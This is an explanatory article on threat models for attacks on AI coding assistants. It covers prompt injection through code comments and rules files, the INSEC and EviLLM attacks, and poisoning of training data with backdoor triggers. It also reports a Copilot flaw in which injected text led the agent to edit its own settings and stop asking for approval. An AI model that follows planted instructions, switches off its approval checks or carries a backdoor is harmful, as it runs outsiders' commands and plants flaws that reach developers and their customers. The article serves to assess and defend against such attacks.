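# Threat models for attacks on AI coding assistants: judging what access and knowledge an attacker could have

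## Coding assistants, the attacks on them, and what a threat model states

An AI coding assistant is a product that uses a language model to write or change program code. It includes both the model and the editor plug-in or terminal program that collects text, sends it to the model and acts on the answer. Examples include GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Security researchers have described many ways to make these products write insecure code or carry out an outsider's commands. Each attack depends on assumptions about what the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows. A threat model is a statement of those assumptions.

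Suppose a team of programmers keeps its project in a shared repository, which stores files together with their history. An attacker has added a comment to a file of helper functions for contacting web servers. A comment is a note for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program, but a language model still reads it.

### How a request becomes model input

A language model takes in text and continues it. All the text it receives for one request is its context, and the developer using the assistant usually writes very little of it.

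The simpler products are completion tools, which only suggest code for the developer to accept or reject. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot inline suggestions, the software takes the code around the cursor, adds snippets from other tabs open in the editor, and sends the result to the model. GitHub (2023) had earlier explained that the software chose those snippets by searching every open file for pieces resembling the code near the cursor, and that its engineers found a very low bar for resemblance gave the best suggestions. So the comment in the helper file can end up in a request about a different file if the developer has the helper file open and the code beside the comment is similar enough to the code near the cursor.

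A coding agent also reads files, runs commands and changes a project over many steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's terminal agent, builds the model's input. Codex combines general instructions, a list of tools (actions the model may request, such as running a command), a description of the agent's permissions, standing instructions from several sources, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the developer's message. The model then either answers or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, Codex runs it, appends the output to everything that came before, and sends the whole text back to the model. One request from the developer can set off hundreds of these rounds.

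This is how the comment reaches the model. The developer asks for a fix to a login fault, the model requests the contents of the helper file, and the comment arrives with the rest of the file in the next round, without anyone having pasted it.

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives illustrative figures for a Claude Code session. Before the developer types anything, the context holds about 7,850 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). These include 1,800 tokens from the project's rules file, a text file of standing instructions that loads automatically, as well as short descriptions of the available skills, which are text files that give the agent extra abilities. The developer's request adds 45 tokens. The first file the agent opens adds 2,400, and the developer sees only a one-line notice that the agent has read it.

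Products label the parts of the model's input. Codex gives each item a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, although the standing instructions and the developer's typed request have the same role, "user". But a label is only a hint to the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes many of the weaknesses in such systems to sending data and instructions to the model through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A model can treat a code comment as an instruction for much the same reason.

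### What completion tools and coding agents can damage

Suppose the comment falsely states that this project always turns off certificate checks, which confirm that a program has reached the right server. A completion tool may then suggest new code without these checks. The suggestion has no effect until the developer accepts it, and the harm comes later, when the flawed program is in use.

To target an agent, the attacker could instead write a comment that tells any AI tool working on the file to run a certain script first. If the agent complies, the damage happens immediately, on the developer's own machine. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents warns that the terminal agent may propose commands that delete files or format a hard drive. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, add that developers tend to work with high privileges, so an attacker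 who controls the assistant may be able to move from one laptop to the systems that serve customers.

But agents differ considerably. According to GitHub, Copilot's terminal agent asks before changing files or running potentially dangerous commands, but the developer can turn off all these prompts, and typically does so when letting it work unattended. Copilot's cloud agent runs in a temporary environment behind a firewall and can write to only one branch (a separate line of changes) in one repository, so the same comment in the same file is a much smaller problem there.

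*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides coding assistants into three generations: completion from 2020, chat from 2022, and agents from 2024. The later generations did not replace the earlier ones. Copilot still offers both inline suggestions and agents, so "an attack on Copilot" is too vague to judge.

### The parts of a threat model

*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) defines threat models as assumptions about an adversary's knowledge and capabilities. A usable threat model also states the attacker's goal and what is assumed to be safe.

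A threat model needs to state the attacker's goal specifically, because the goal determines what counts as success. "Make the assistant insecure" is too vague. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) lists more specific goals for attacks on an assistant that works on GitHub repositories, including producing a patch that harms only the projects that later build on the code, leaking confidential material from repositories the attacker can't access, and running the attacker's code on the hosting platform. Each of these goals would need its own test.

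Access is what the attacker can read, write or query. The attacker who writes the malicious comment must be able to change a file in the team's repository, or persuade somebody on the team to accept the change. *Lessons from Penetration Tests* assumes an attacker with less access, who cannot write to the target repository. Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers at three levels of access. Attackers at the lowest level can place content in issues (bug reports and requests), code comments or web pages. Those at the second can also publish tools or skills, and those at the third can also interfere with network traffic. A threat model is more useful when it also states what the attacker cannot do. In *SkillShield* (2026), the attacker may plant instructions in project files but cannot alter the agent's code, the model, or the system prompt (the instructions that the agent's operator places ahead of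 everything else).

An attacker may know about the model, the software around it and the developer's task, but researchers usually report only what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack assumes the attacker can see the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, while a black-box attack doesn't require this. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they use only the interfaces open to ordinary users, and describes a range of "gray-box" cases in between. These labels don't describe what the attacker knows about the software or the task. For example, OpenAI publishes the source code of its Codex terminal agent, including the instructions written for particular models, so an attacker can study how a file's contents will reach the model without seeing its parameters. The labels can also mean different things in different papers. *Lessons from Penetration Tests*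 uses "black-box" more strictly, for an attacker who sees neither the model's internal state nor its prompts.

The last part of a threat model is what it assumes to be safe. *AgentBouncer* (2026) explicitly trusts the agent software as installed from its vendor, the core of the operating system, the installed system tools and the company that provides the model. A related concept is the trust boundary, the point at which a product stops treating material as untrusted, for instance after the developer approves a folder. If the team's agent treats everything in the repository as the team's own, the malicious comment crossed that boundary when somebody merged it.

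Filled in for the comment, the four parts come out differently for the two kinds of product:

| Part | Comment aimed at a completion tool | Comment aimed at a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The developer accepts code that lacks a certificate check | The agent runs the attacker's script on the developer's machine |
| Access | Write to a file that the developer keeps open | Write to a file that the agent reads during a task |
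| Knowledge | What code the developer is likely to be writing | Which tools the agent has, and which tasks lead it to the file |
| Taken as safe | The model, the editor and the vendor's servers | The same, plus the operating system and the agent's permission checks |

Every entry under access and knowledge is a prerequisite, a condition that must hold for the attack to work.

### Three families of attack

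Attackers can interfere with a coding assistant during training, during use, or through the software around the model. A malicious comment can play a part in all three.

Poisoning means planting material in the data on which a model trains. Often the aim is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists variable names, code snippets and words in comments among the possible triggers. An attacker might publish many projects in which an odd phrase in a comment always comes before code that lacks the certificate check, and hope that a vendor trains on them. The comment in the team's file would then contain only that phrase. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the later input, unless the trigger is something that victims write anyway, such as a common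 file operation, as in the early work on code completion by Schuster and colleagues. Yang and colleagues distinguish this kind of data poisoning from model poisoning, which requires the much stronger assumption that the attacker controls part or all of the training process.

An attacker who alters the context changes what the model reads but not the model itself. The best-known form is indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the developer hides instructions in material the model reads. The comment that tells the agent to run a script is an example. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) begins with a very similar case, in which a developer opens a copy of an outsider's repository whose rules files or source comments contain instructions for agents that can run commands. It rates the remaining risk of injection as medium even with its proposed controls,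 because a well-made instruction could pass the automatic checks and leave only the human reviewer to catch it. The false remark about certificate checks is also altered context, although it misinforms the model without giving it an instruction.

"Someone other than the developer" is hard to define. GitHub raises the question of whether an agent assigned to an issue is following instructions from the person who wrote the issue or from the person who assigned the agent.

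Attacks on the surrounding software target tools, extensions, settings and packages. *AgentBouncer* covers the case of a tool whose behaviour differs from its description. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports a real case in which a compromised software package started the coding assistants already installed on developers' machines, with their permission checks loosened, and used them to search for secrets. That attacker already had a great deal of access, since they were running code on the machine before any model was involved.

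The families overlap. Maloyan and Namiot describe a Copilot flaw, patched by Microsoft in August 2025, in which text in an issue or a code comment could lead the agent to edit its own settings so that it no longer asked for approval. The attack altered the agent's context, which then led to a change in the software. Rules files also fit both families, because they are plain text that enters the context and the product treats them as configuration.

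### What an attack success rate measures

Papers usually summarize an attack by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which it reaches its stated goal under the test's conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this rate estimates an underlying probability, which a threat model has to define. Their threat model consists of a criterion for success, a distribution of attacker goals from which the trials are sampled, and the conditions that apply (constraints, resources and information). Changing any of these changes what the rate measures. The rate also depends on whether a study counts one attempt per goal or the best of several.

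Their example is jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a model out of its restrictions. There the attacker is already at the keyboard, and access is hardly in doubt. With coding assistants it often is, and the conditions do much more of the work. To test the malicious comment, researchers write it into a file themselves, give the agent a task that leads to that file, and count how often the agent obeys. They have granted the access and the knowledge before the first trial. In symbols:

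P(attack succeeds in use) = P(prerequisites hold) × P(success, given that they hold)

The success rate estimates only the second factor. In an invented example, one attack works in 80 per cent of trials, but its prerequisites hold in only one working session out of 500, so it succeeds in 0.16 per cent of sessions. Another works in only 10 per cent of trials, but its prerequisites hold in half of all sessions, so it succeeds in 5 per cent, about thirty times as often. Ranking the two attacks by their published success rates would put them in the wrong order.

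Yang and colleagues say an attacker could realistically supply less than 5 per cent of a model's training data, but two poisoning papers they cite assumed 5 to 20 per cent and 5 to 12 per cent. Success rates measured at the upper end of those ranges apply to an attacker who already controls a tenth or more of the training set.

The first factor, practicality, is how likely an attack's prerequisites are to hold in use. It is seldom quantified, and evidence for it has to come from outside the experiment: from how companies collect training data, who can write to the files an agent reads, and what developers approve in practice. Technical strength is judged separately, by how new, general and effective the method is. An attack can rate high on one and low on the other, and white-box attacks are the usual example. NIST concedes that they rest on very strong assumptions, but says the main reason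 to study them is to test systems and their defences against the worst case.

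## Listing what an attack needs and what it adds

A published success rate covers only the trials that researchers set up, so an assessor first has to list everything they supplied that the attack needs, including prerequisites the paper doesn't state. The assessor then checks what the attack adds for someone who already has the access it assumes, because some attacks need so much access that the attacker could do the same harm without the attack.

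### Finding the prerequisites

The easiest way to build the list is to start from the harm and work backwards, asking at each point what must have happened just before. Take the malicious comment in the team's repository, in the version that tells a coding agent to run a script. For the script to do damage, all of these must hold:

- The attacker gets the comment into the repository, and nobody removes it before the agent arrives.
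- The developer uses a coding agent on this project.
- The developer gives the agent a task that leads it to open the helper file.
- The model treats the comment as an instruction and requests the command.
- The product runs the command, because the developer approves it, has turned off approval prompts, or relies on an automatic check that lets it pass.
- The script works on that machine, with its operating system, network connection and privileges.
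- The script reaches something the attacker wants before anybody stops it.

A condition belongs on the list if the attack would fail without it. The length of the list alone is a poor measure of how hard the attack is, because one unlikely condition hinders an attacker more than six that almost always hold.

Authors usually describe the attacker's access under the heading "threat model". Other conditions appear in the description of how they ran the tests, where they can look like mere conveniences. Settings are especially easy to miss. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 84 per cent for malicious rules files, with the coding assistants set to run commands without asking. The body of the paper states that assumption openly, but the abstract gives only the rate, so anyone who takes the figure from the abstract will miss a condition the attack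 needs.

Defences outside the model belong on the list too. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the four layers Facebook uses to stop spam. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for accounts or permissions obtained illegitimately, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines the content of the post. A spammer has to get past all four, and typically cannot tell which one blocked an attempt. Academic papers tend to picture a single classifier that reads a post and blocks or allows it. A researcher who beats a copy of that classifier has skipped three prerequisites, which are getting past the other layers. A threat model for a coding assistant has the same gap if it leaves out code review, security scanners and the company's firewall.

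### Turning the list into a probability

Suppose an attacker publishes a rules file with a hidden instruction in it. The next, illustrative calculation uses the 84 per cent from the tests and two invented figures: 1 developer in 1,000 imports the file, and commands run without approval for half of those who do.

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.00042

The attack would harm 0.042 per cent of developers, or 42 in 100,000, even though it worked in more than four out of five trials.

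Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Written out in full, the calculation is:

P(victim) = P(imports the file) × P(commands run unapproved, given the import) × P(attack succeeds, given both)

So the 50 per cent has to describe developers who import rules files from strangers, and they may well be less cautious than average. If 90 per cent of them let commands run unapproved, the result rises to about 76 victims in 100,000. Multiplying averages for the whole population would miss this increase. The success rate also has to match the other factors. The 84 per cent came from tests in which commands ran unapproved, so it doesn't apply to developers who check every command.

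There is some evidence for the middle factor. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study which found that new users of Claude Code fully auto-approve about 20 per cent of their sessions. Replacing 50 per cent with 20 gives about 17 victims in 100,000. But the 20 per cent is a share of sessions, while the calculation needs a share of developers, and a rules file stays in the project and loads in every session. If each session independently had a 20 per cent chance of being fully auto-approved, the chance of at least one such session in ten would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Sessions aren't independent, because some people auto-approve everything and others never do, so the right value for ten sessions is probably between 20 and 89 per cent.

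What an attack needs can also change when a product changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which an automated check reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. In late October 2026 Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans. For those users, "commands run unapproved" no longer describes the prerequisite very well, because usually no person approves the command and the attacker needs the automated check to misjudge it. Analysts can't estimate how often the check will misjudge a command from how often people used to click "approve".

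A rate of 0.042 per cent can still make an attack worthwhile. Publishing a rules file takes about the same effort whether a hundred developers see it or a hundred thousand, and the 42 machines compromised in the larger group may be worth an afternoon's work. In a talk on phishing, Apruzzese (2022) notes that most phishing attacks fail, and that phishers know this but carry on anyway. The same rate is of little use to a spy targeting one company with 50 developers, where the expected number of victims is 0.021, or roughly a 2 per cent chance of compromising anyone. That attacker would have to raise one of the factors, for instance by befriending a developer and recommending the file in person.

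The probability of an attack also has to be weighed together with the damage it would do. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris define risk exposure as the probability of an attack multiplied by the cost of its consequences, and use it to judge when a defence is worth having. In their example, a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks. A hardened version that resists every attack is worth having only if its accuracy stays above 94.05 per cent, even if hardening costs nothing. They conclude that most companies shouldn't build one. However, the example treats an ordinary error and a successful attack as equally harmful, and they accept that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude. It often will for coding assistants, because one compromised developer may ship code to thousands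 of customers.

### Testing what the attack adds

The second step compares two attackers with the same access, one using the attack in the paper and the other using the simplest method available. The attack adds whatever the first attacker can achieve that the second can't. Vendors apply the same test to vulnerability reports, as when Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2026) likens a report that assumed administrator rights to complaining that a door lock opens from the inside. Apruzzese and colleagues give a similar warning about research papers: a sophisticated attack that requires little knowledge or capability may be unrealistic if a simpler method reaches the same goal.

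*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler et al., 2025) describes INSEC, a clever attack designed to make completion tools suggest insecure code. It assumes considerable access, because INSEC adds a short comment to every request on its way to the model. The comment goes just above the line that the model is to complete, and the developer never sees it.

The attacker finds a suitable comment in advance by automated trial and error. The search starts with a pool of candidate comments, some built from words that distinguish insecure code from secure code. It tries each candidate on a set of security-sensitive programming tasks and uses a code scanner to count the insecure completions. It then keeps the best candidates, changes a few of their tokens at random and repeats the process. The search uses nothing from the model except its answers, so INSEC is a black-box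 attack.

Jenko and colleagues tested 16 types of weakness in five programming languages. On average, the share of insecure completions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct rose from 22 to 73 per cent, and the code it wrote for ordinary tasks worked about as often as before. Finding a comment for one type of weakness cost at most $5.80. Comments developed on two small open models also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, raising the rate to 55 and 59 per cent, so an attacker could find comments without querying the target. These rates apply only to tasks that have both a secure and an insecure solution, which excludes work such as adjusting page layouts.

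Jenko and colleagues wrote a malicious plug-in for the editor Visual Studio Code to deliver the comment. The plug-in finds the GitHub Copilot extension on the same machine and alters that extension's code. For ethical reasons, they did not try it on real users. They argue that the route is realistic because marketplace scans are easy to evade and malicious plug-ins have been downloaded millions of times. They also point out that such a plug-in can run any command with the user's privileges.

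That is good evidence for the first step of the assessment but raises a problem for the second. Someone who can run any command as the developer can already copy the source code, steal passwords and access keys, and write a flaw directly into the project, so it is unclear what they would gain by getting a language model to suggest one.

The attack's most plausible advantage is stealth. Using stolen keys tends to leave traces, and a direct edit shows up as a change the developer doesn't remember making. A flaw that the developer accepted from Copilot looks like an honest mistake, and the project's history lists the developer as its author. However, the plug-in has to tamper with another product's files, and a check on those files could expose it.

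Persistence is another answer, because the flaw stays in the code after the plug-in has gone and the developer has changed every password. Reach is another, because the finished program may run on customers' servers that the developer's laptop can't access. But a flaw written directly into the project would also persist and reach customers if nobody noticed it, so both advantages depend on the flaw going unnoticed. A useful experiment would compare how many flaws reviewers catch when developers accepted them as suggestions and when a plug-in wrote them into the files, using a separate group of reviewers for each.

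On balance, INSEC adds something for an attacker who already controls a plug-in, and because it costs under $6, even a small benefit can make it worthwhile. It doesn't make that control easier to get. If malicious plug-ins are widespread, every attack that uses one becomes more likely, including plain theft, so this doesn't change how INSEC compares with the other attacks.

The verdict would be different for an attacker who could only write to a shared file. That person can't run commands on the developer's machine, so a comment that steers the model would be a real gain. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) provides newer evidence that models are susceptible to such comments. When the code around a request contained insecure instructions, ten open-weight models wrote code with at least medium-severity weaknesses 77 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 5 per cent normally. The paper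 leaves a full end-to-end attack study to future work. INSEC's results don't show how well this attack would work either, because an attacker who edits a shared file can't choose where the developer will type. INSEC's comment always sits directly above the line to complete, which gave the best results of the seven positions that Jenko and colleagues tried.

### EviLLM and the choice of baseline

EviLLM has the same goal as INSEC but assumes the attacker has different access. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, October 2026) considers developers who ask ChatGPT for code in a web browser and paste the answer into their own project. The researchers built two versions of EviLLM.

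In one version, the attacker has stolen the victim's ChatGPT login and uses it to fill in Custom Instructions, a setting whose text ChatGPT adds to every prompt. According to the paper, as of June 2025 nothing notified the user when somebody changed this setting, even from another continent. In the other version, a malicious browser extension sends a copy of each prompt to the attacker's own model, which writes a flawed version of the program. The victim sees ChatGPT's genuine answer on the screen, but the "copy" button puts the flawed version on the clipboard.

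Ryu and colleagues offer evidence that criminals already have this kind of access. They cite a report by the security company Cisco Talos that 26 per cent of its incident-response cases in 2023 involved valid accounts. They also cite two compromises of browser extensions, which affected 3.2 million and 2.6 million users. These figures show that the access exists, but not that anyone who has it would use it to plant flaws in code.

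The EviLLM paper applies a version of the second test when it excludes attackers who can edit files on the victim's computer, because they could already plant flaws without AI. The stolen login does well on this test. A ChatGPT password alone lets a thief read old conversations but not alter the victim's software, and EviLLM adds a way to do that. The extension is a closer call, because one that can rewrite the clipboard could swap in flawed code without AI. The attacker's model adds the ability to produce a plausible flawed program for whatever the victim asked for. The extension needs only the clipboard, the ChatGPT page and a connection to the attacker's server, which is far less access than INSEC's plug-in has.

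EviLLM also casts doubt on one of the arguments for INSEC. Jenko and colleagues reject the idea of sending the victim's requests to a malicious model because matching a commercial tool's quality and speed would take considerable resources. EviLLM's extension did roughly what they rejected, using Llama 3.2, a small free model with 3 billion parameters. The comparison has limits, because a completion tool has to respond as the developer types, and EviLLM's matching is crude. EviLLM swaps the code only when ChatGPT and the attacker's model each return exactly one piece of code in the same language, which is another prerequisite that larger tasks will often fail to meet.

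In a user study, 7 of 8 people working with the altered instructions and 10 of 13 working with the extension submitted code with both planted flaws. Most were graduate students with security training. All 21 worked under attack, so the study can't show how many flaws they would have submitted with an untouched ChatGPT. That comparison matters because in separate tests ChatGPT produced some types of weakness, including unrestricted file uploads and badly set permissions, in response to innocent prompts. The authors label these cases "dead on arrival" and note that the attacker need not do anything, but they still count them among the 13 types of weakness that EviLLM can inject.

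INSEC's evaluation is better on this point because Jenko and colleagues also measured the rate without the attack. It was 22%, compared with 73% under attack, so INSEC added 51 percentage points. Without such a baseline, a success rate includes failures that would have happened anyway. *Hidden in the Comments* also reports a baseline, so the attack's effect can be calculated in the same way.

### Whether researchers assume too much

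INSEC and EviLLM are only two examples of the access that researchers grant their attackers. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) gives broader evidence from a survey of 271 people who work on AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. The researchers worked out what access each of the six most studied attacks needs, and asked respondents what outsiders could reach in their own systems. All six threat models occurred in practice, but the researchers also found research "often too generous with the attacker".

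In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. The white-box version requires access to the model and the ability to feed it inputs, and only 4.1 per cent of respondents gave outsiders both. For black-box evasion, the figure was 34.6 per cent. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, but fewer than 11 per cent of respondents drew a share of that size from public sources.

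The survey also compared the number of queries that attacks need with the number that companies allow. Black-box evasion and model stealing (copying a model by collecting its answers) both depend on sending the model many inputs.

| Number of queries | Evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many | Respondents whose limit was in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
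| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

The other 19.1 per cent did not answer. Hardly any respondents named the range that most of the evasion papers fall in, but the mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because a system that allows unlimited queries also allows 500. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24 per cent of respondents' systems, the total for all the higher limits, and impossible against the 52 per cent that allow fewer than 100 or none.

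It is doubtful how much of this applies to coding assistants. The researchers were interested in people who build or run models, and did not send the questionnaire to anyone who said they worked only with products like ChatGPT. Vendors sell coding assistants to the public, so an attacker can buy an account and practise. INSEC's search used up to 2.1 million input tokens for one type of weakness and still cost little. The number of queries therefore rarely limits an attacker, and write access to a particular developer's files or training data is much harder to get.

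Apruzzese and colleagues studied which methods attackers choose. Much of the research on evasion uses gradients, which are calculated from a model's parameters and show how to change an input to alter the output most. In July 2022 a security company's phishing detector marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them, until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The tricks were simple: blurred or cropped logos, missing company names, and misspellings such as "Passwrd" for "Password". None of these required gradients, although the researchers acknowledge that nobody can prove from a finished page how it was made.

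They also studied a contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure the effort an attack takes, and by that measure the winners needed about half as much as the third-placed team. But the winners were two people who finished on day 42, while the third-placed team was one person who finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated the work and spent little effort. The winners had waited to see how their rivals did, so the 42 days overstate their labour. Even so, an attack that uses few queries can take a lot of skilled time, which is usually what an attacker is short of.

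*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the argument about gradients. Real attackers may well work by trial and error, but the paper assumes that they follow much the same strategy as a researcher, except that they pick changes at random instead of calculating them. On this assumption, a gradient attack reasonably approximates what a patient amateur could do. That is plausible for finding weak points in a model, but it doesn't show that the attack's prerequisites are met, since the amateur still has to get the altered input to the model.

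Both bodies of evidence are older than coding agents. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in 2022 about spam filters and phishing detectors, and the survey closed in mid-2023. Their general finding, that attackers use the easiest method that works, still seems sound, but the easiest methods have changed. A phisher without expertise had to guess which logo to blur to get past an image classifier, whereas an attacker can target a coding agent by writing an instruction in plain English and leaving it where the agent will read it.

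## Judging whether an attacker could place text in the training data

Unlike INSEC and EviLLM, poisoning doesn't require access to the developer's machine or account, because the attacker's material reaches the model before the developer starts using it. The access it does require depends on the stage of training, and researchers use the word "poisoning" for attacks that require very different kinds of access.

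In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from an enormous collection, most of which its maker copies from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page or a code repository has some chance of getting text into that collection, but can't decide what the maker keeps.

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a smaller set of data chosen for a purpose. A company might fine-tune a model on its own code, in which case the people with access are its employees, its contractors and outsiders whose contributions it merges. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility less. An insider who can get poisoned files merged could usually get a flaw merged directly, so poisoning helps only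 if the model carries the flaw into projects the insider can't change. Many papers on fine-tuning, however, assume that the model maker downloads public repositories, in which case anyone could place text in the data.

Model poisoning means tampering with the model itself. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) lists likely attackers, such as whoever controls the editor plug-in that contains the model or the server that trains it. It notes that software teams trace every line of code to the person who wrote it, but typically don't track the history of a model's parameters. An attacker can get the same control without a break-in by publishing a doctored model for others to download. This attacker chooses every training example, but has to get people to use the model.

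An attacker who can only supply text needs more steps to succeed. The text has to become public, the model maker has to collect it, it has to survive filtering and the removal of duplicates, its effect has to survive later training, and the trigger has to appear while a developer is using the assistant. Most experiments start partway through this sequence.

### Poisoned code in public repositories

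In one of their attacks on code completion tools, Schuster and colleagues tried to make the tool suggest ECB, a weak encryption mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical scrambled blocks. They added at least 800 doctored files to a training set of 2,800 popular Python repositories and trained two models on it. In the model built on OpenAI's GPT-2, ECB had never been the top suggestion before the attack and always was afterward. In the other, a Microsoft design called Pythia, ECB never became the top suggestion. The trigger was the line where a programmer chooses an encryption mode, so the attacker didn't need to do anything after training.

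Model makers at the time typically chose repositories by their GitHub stars, which any user can give to any repository. About 600 stars put a Python repository in the top 5,000, and several promotion services offered to sell stars, forks and followers. The training set in the experiment came from the 3,400 most-starred repositories with usable files, so an attacker might have needed more than 600 stars to get into a similar set.

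The 800 files contained about 180,000 lines. A single repository holding all of them would look odd, since only 1.5 per cent of repositories had more or bigger files. But repositories of that size supplied 42 per cent of the lines in the training set, so a model maker can't simply exclude them. An attacker could also spread the files across several repositories.

This is decent evidence that fake popularity was for sale in 2020. It doesn't show that a repository with bought stars ended up in anyone's training set, because Schuster and colleagues added the files to the training data themselves.

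Later studies kept the assumption about collection and worked on getting past filters. A scanner that looks for known weaknesses would catch the files in the ECB attack because they contain the insecure code. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) moved that kind of code into docstrings, the explanatory text inside Python programs, which scanners generally skip. In the version that gives the paper its name, they also left out a telltale word. Each poisoned file has a random word in its place and the same random word earlier in the file, so the model learns to copy the earlier word into the later spot. If a developer's program contains the telltale word in the earlier spot, the model copies it and completes the insecure code.

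*TrojanPuzzle: Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models* tests the attack on a model with 350 million parameters, fine-tuned on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2 per cent) were poisoned. With TrojanPuzzle, at least one of ten suggestions was insecure for 20.42 per cent of the test prompts, averaged over four types of weakness. The figure was about 41 per cent when the docstrings contained all of the insecure code. Doubling the training set to 160,000 files halved the poisoned share but barely changed TrojanPuzzle's result, which was 20.0 per cent.

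The 160 files consisted of 16 near-copies of each of 10 files. Aghakhani and colleagues removed duplicates from their GitHub data before adding the poison, so the poison never went through that step. They acknowledge that a filter for near-duplicates could catch it, but argue that adding random comment lines would evade the filter. Their "fine-tuning" follows the last stage of training for Salesforce's public CodeGen models, which used Python code from GitHub, rather than a company adapting a model to its own code. Their attacker therefore only needs public repositories.

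Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, raise two objections to hiding poison in docstrings. A model maker may strip out such text before training, and a scanner can still catch the insecure code when the model suggests it. Their own attack, CodeBreaker, uses GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code so that scanners miss it both before and after training, while the flaw remains. The attacker still relies on inflating a repository's popularity on GitHub. Attacks became much harder to filter out between 2020 and 2024, but the explanation of how model makers collect the poisoned files did not change.

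### What share of published text gets through

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured the middle of the chain for comments under web pages, not for code. The attacker in the study uses software to post comments on other people's sites, as spammers do, without knowing which pages a model maker will collect.

The researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much pretraining data, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They replaced the real comments with planted ones in their own copies of such pages, then ran the pages through the published tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training set. The planted text remained after conversion to plain text 71.9 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that still contained it passed the filters for format, language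 and quality.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134

So about 0.13 per cent of attempts would end up in the training data. To get n documents in, an attacker has to try n ÷ 0.00134 pages, or roughly 186,000 pages for 250 documents. But only about one page in 29 accepts comments, and software can skip the rest, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments.

The filters do little to stop the attacker in particular. They evaluate whole pages, and pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often (7.2 per cent) than pages with the attacker's comments. An attacker can also run the same public filters beforehand and choose pages that are likely to pass. Removing duplicates made no difference, presumably because the tool compares whole documents and the same comment can appear under many different articles.

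However, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so the 3.4 per cent includes comment sections that might block a bot. Commercial model makers may also use other filters, or have another model rewrite web text before training on it. When the researchers tested rewriting, it removed poison made of gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. They also found that an attacker couldn't use adverts on other people's pages to place text in the training set, because the plain text that reaches it doesn't contain adverts.

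### A fixed number of documents or a share of the data

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly and colleagues. Earlier studies of pretraining stated the amount of poison as a percentage, which implies a bigger training set needs more poison. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

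A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 250 were enough for models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. The TrojanPuzzle result with twice as many files also suggests that an attacker doesn't need to add poisoned documents in proportion to the training data.

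But gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. They didn't test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Rewriting also removes this kind of poison.

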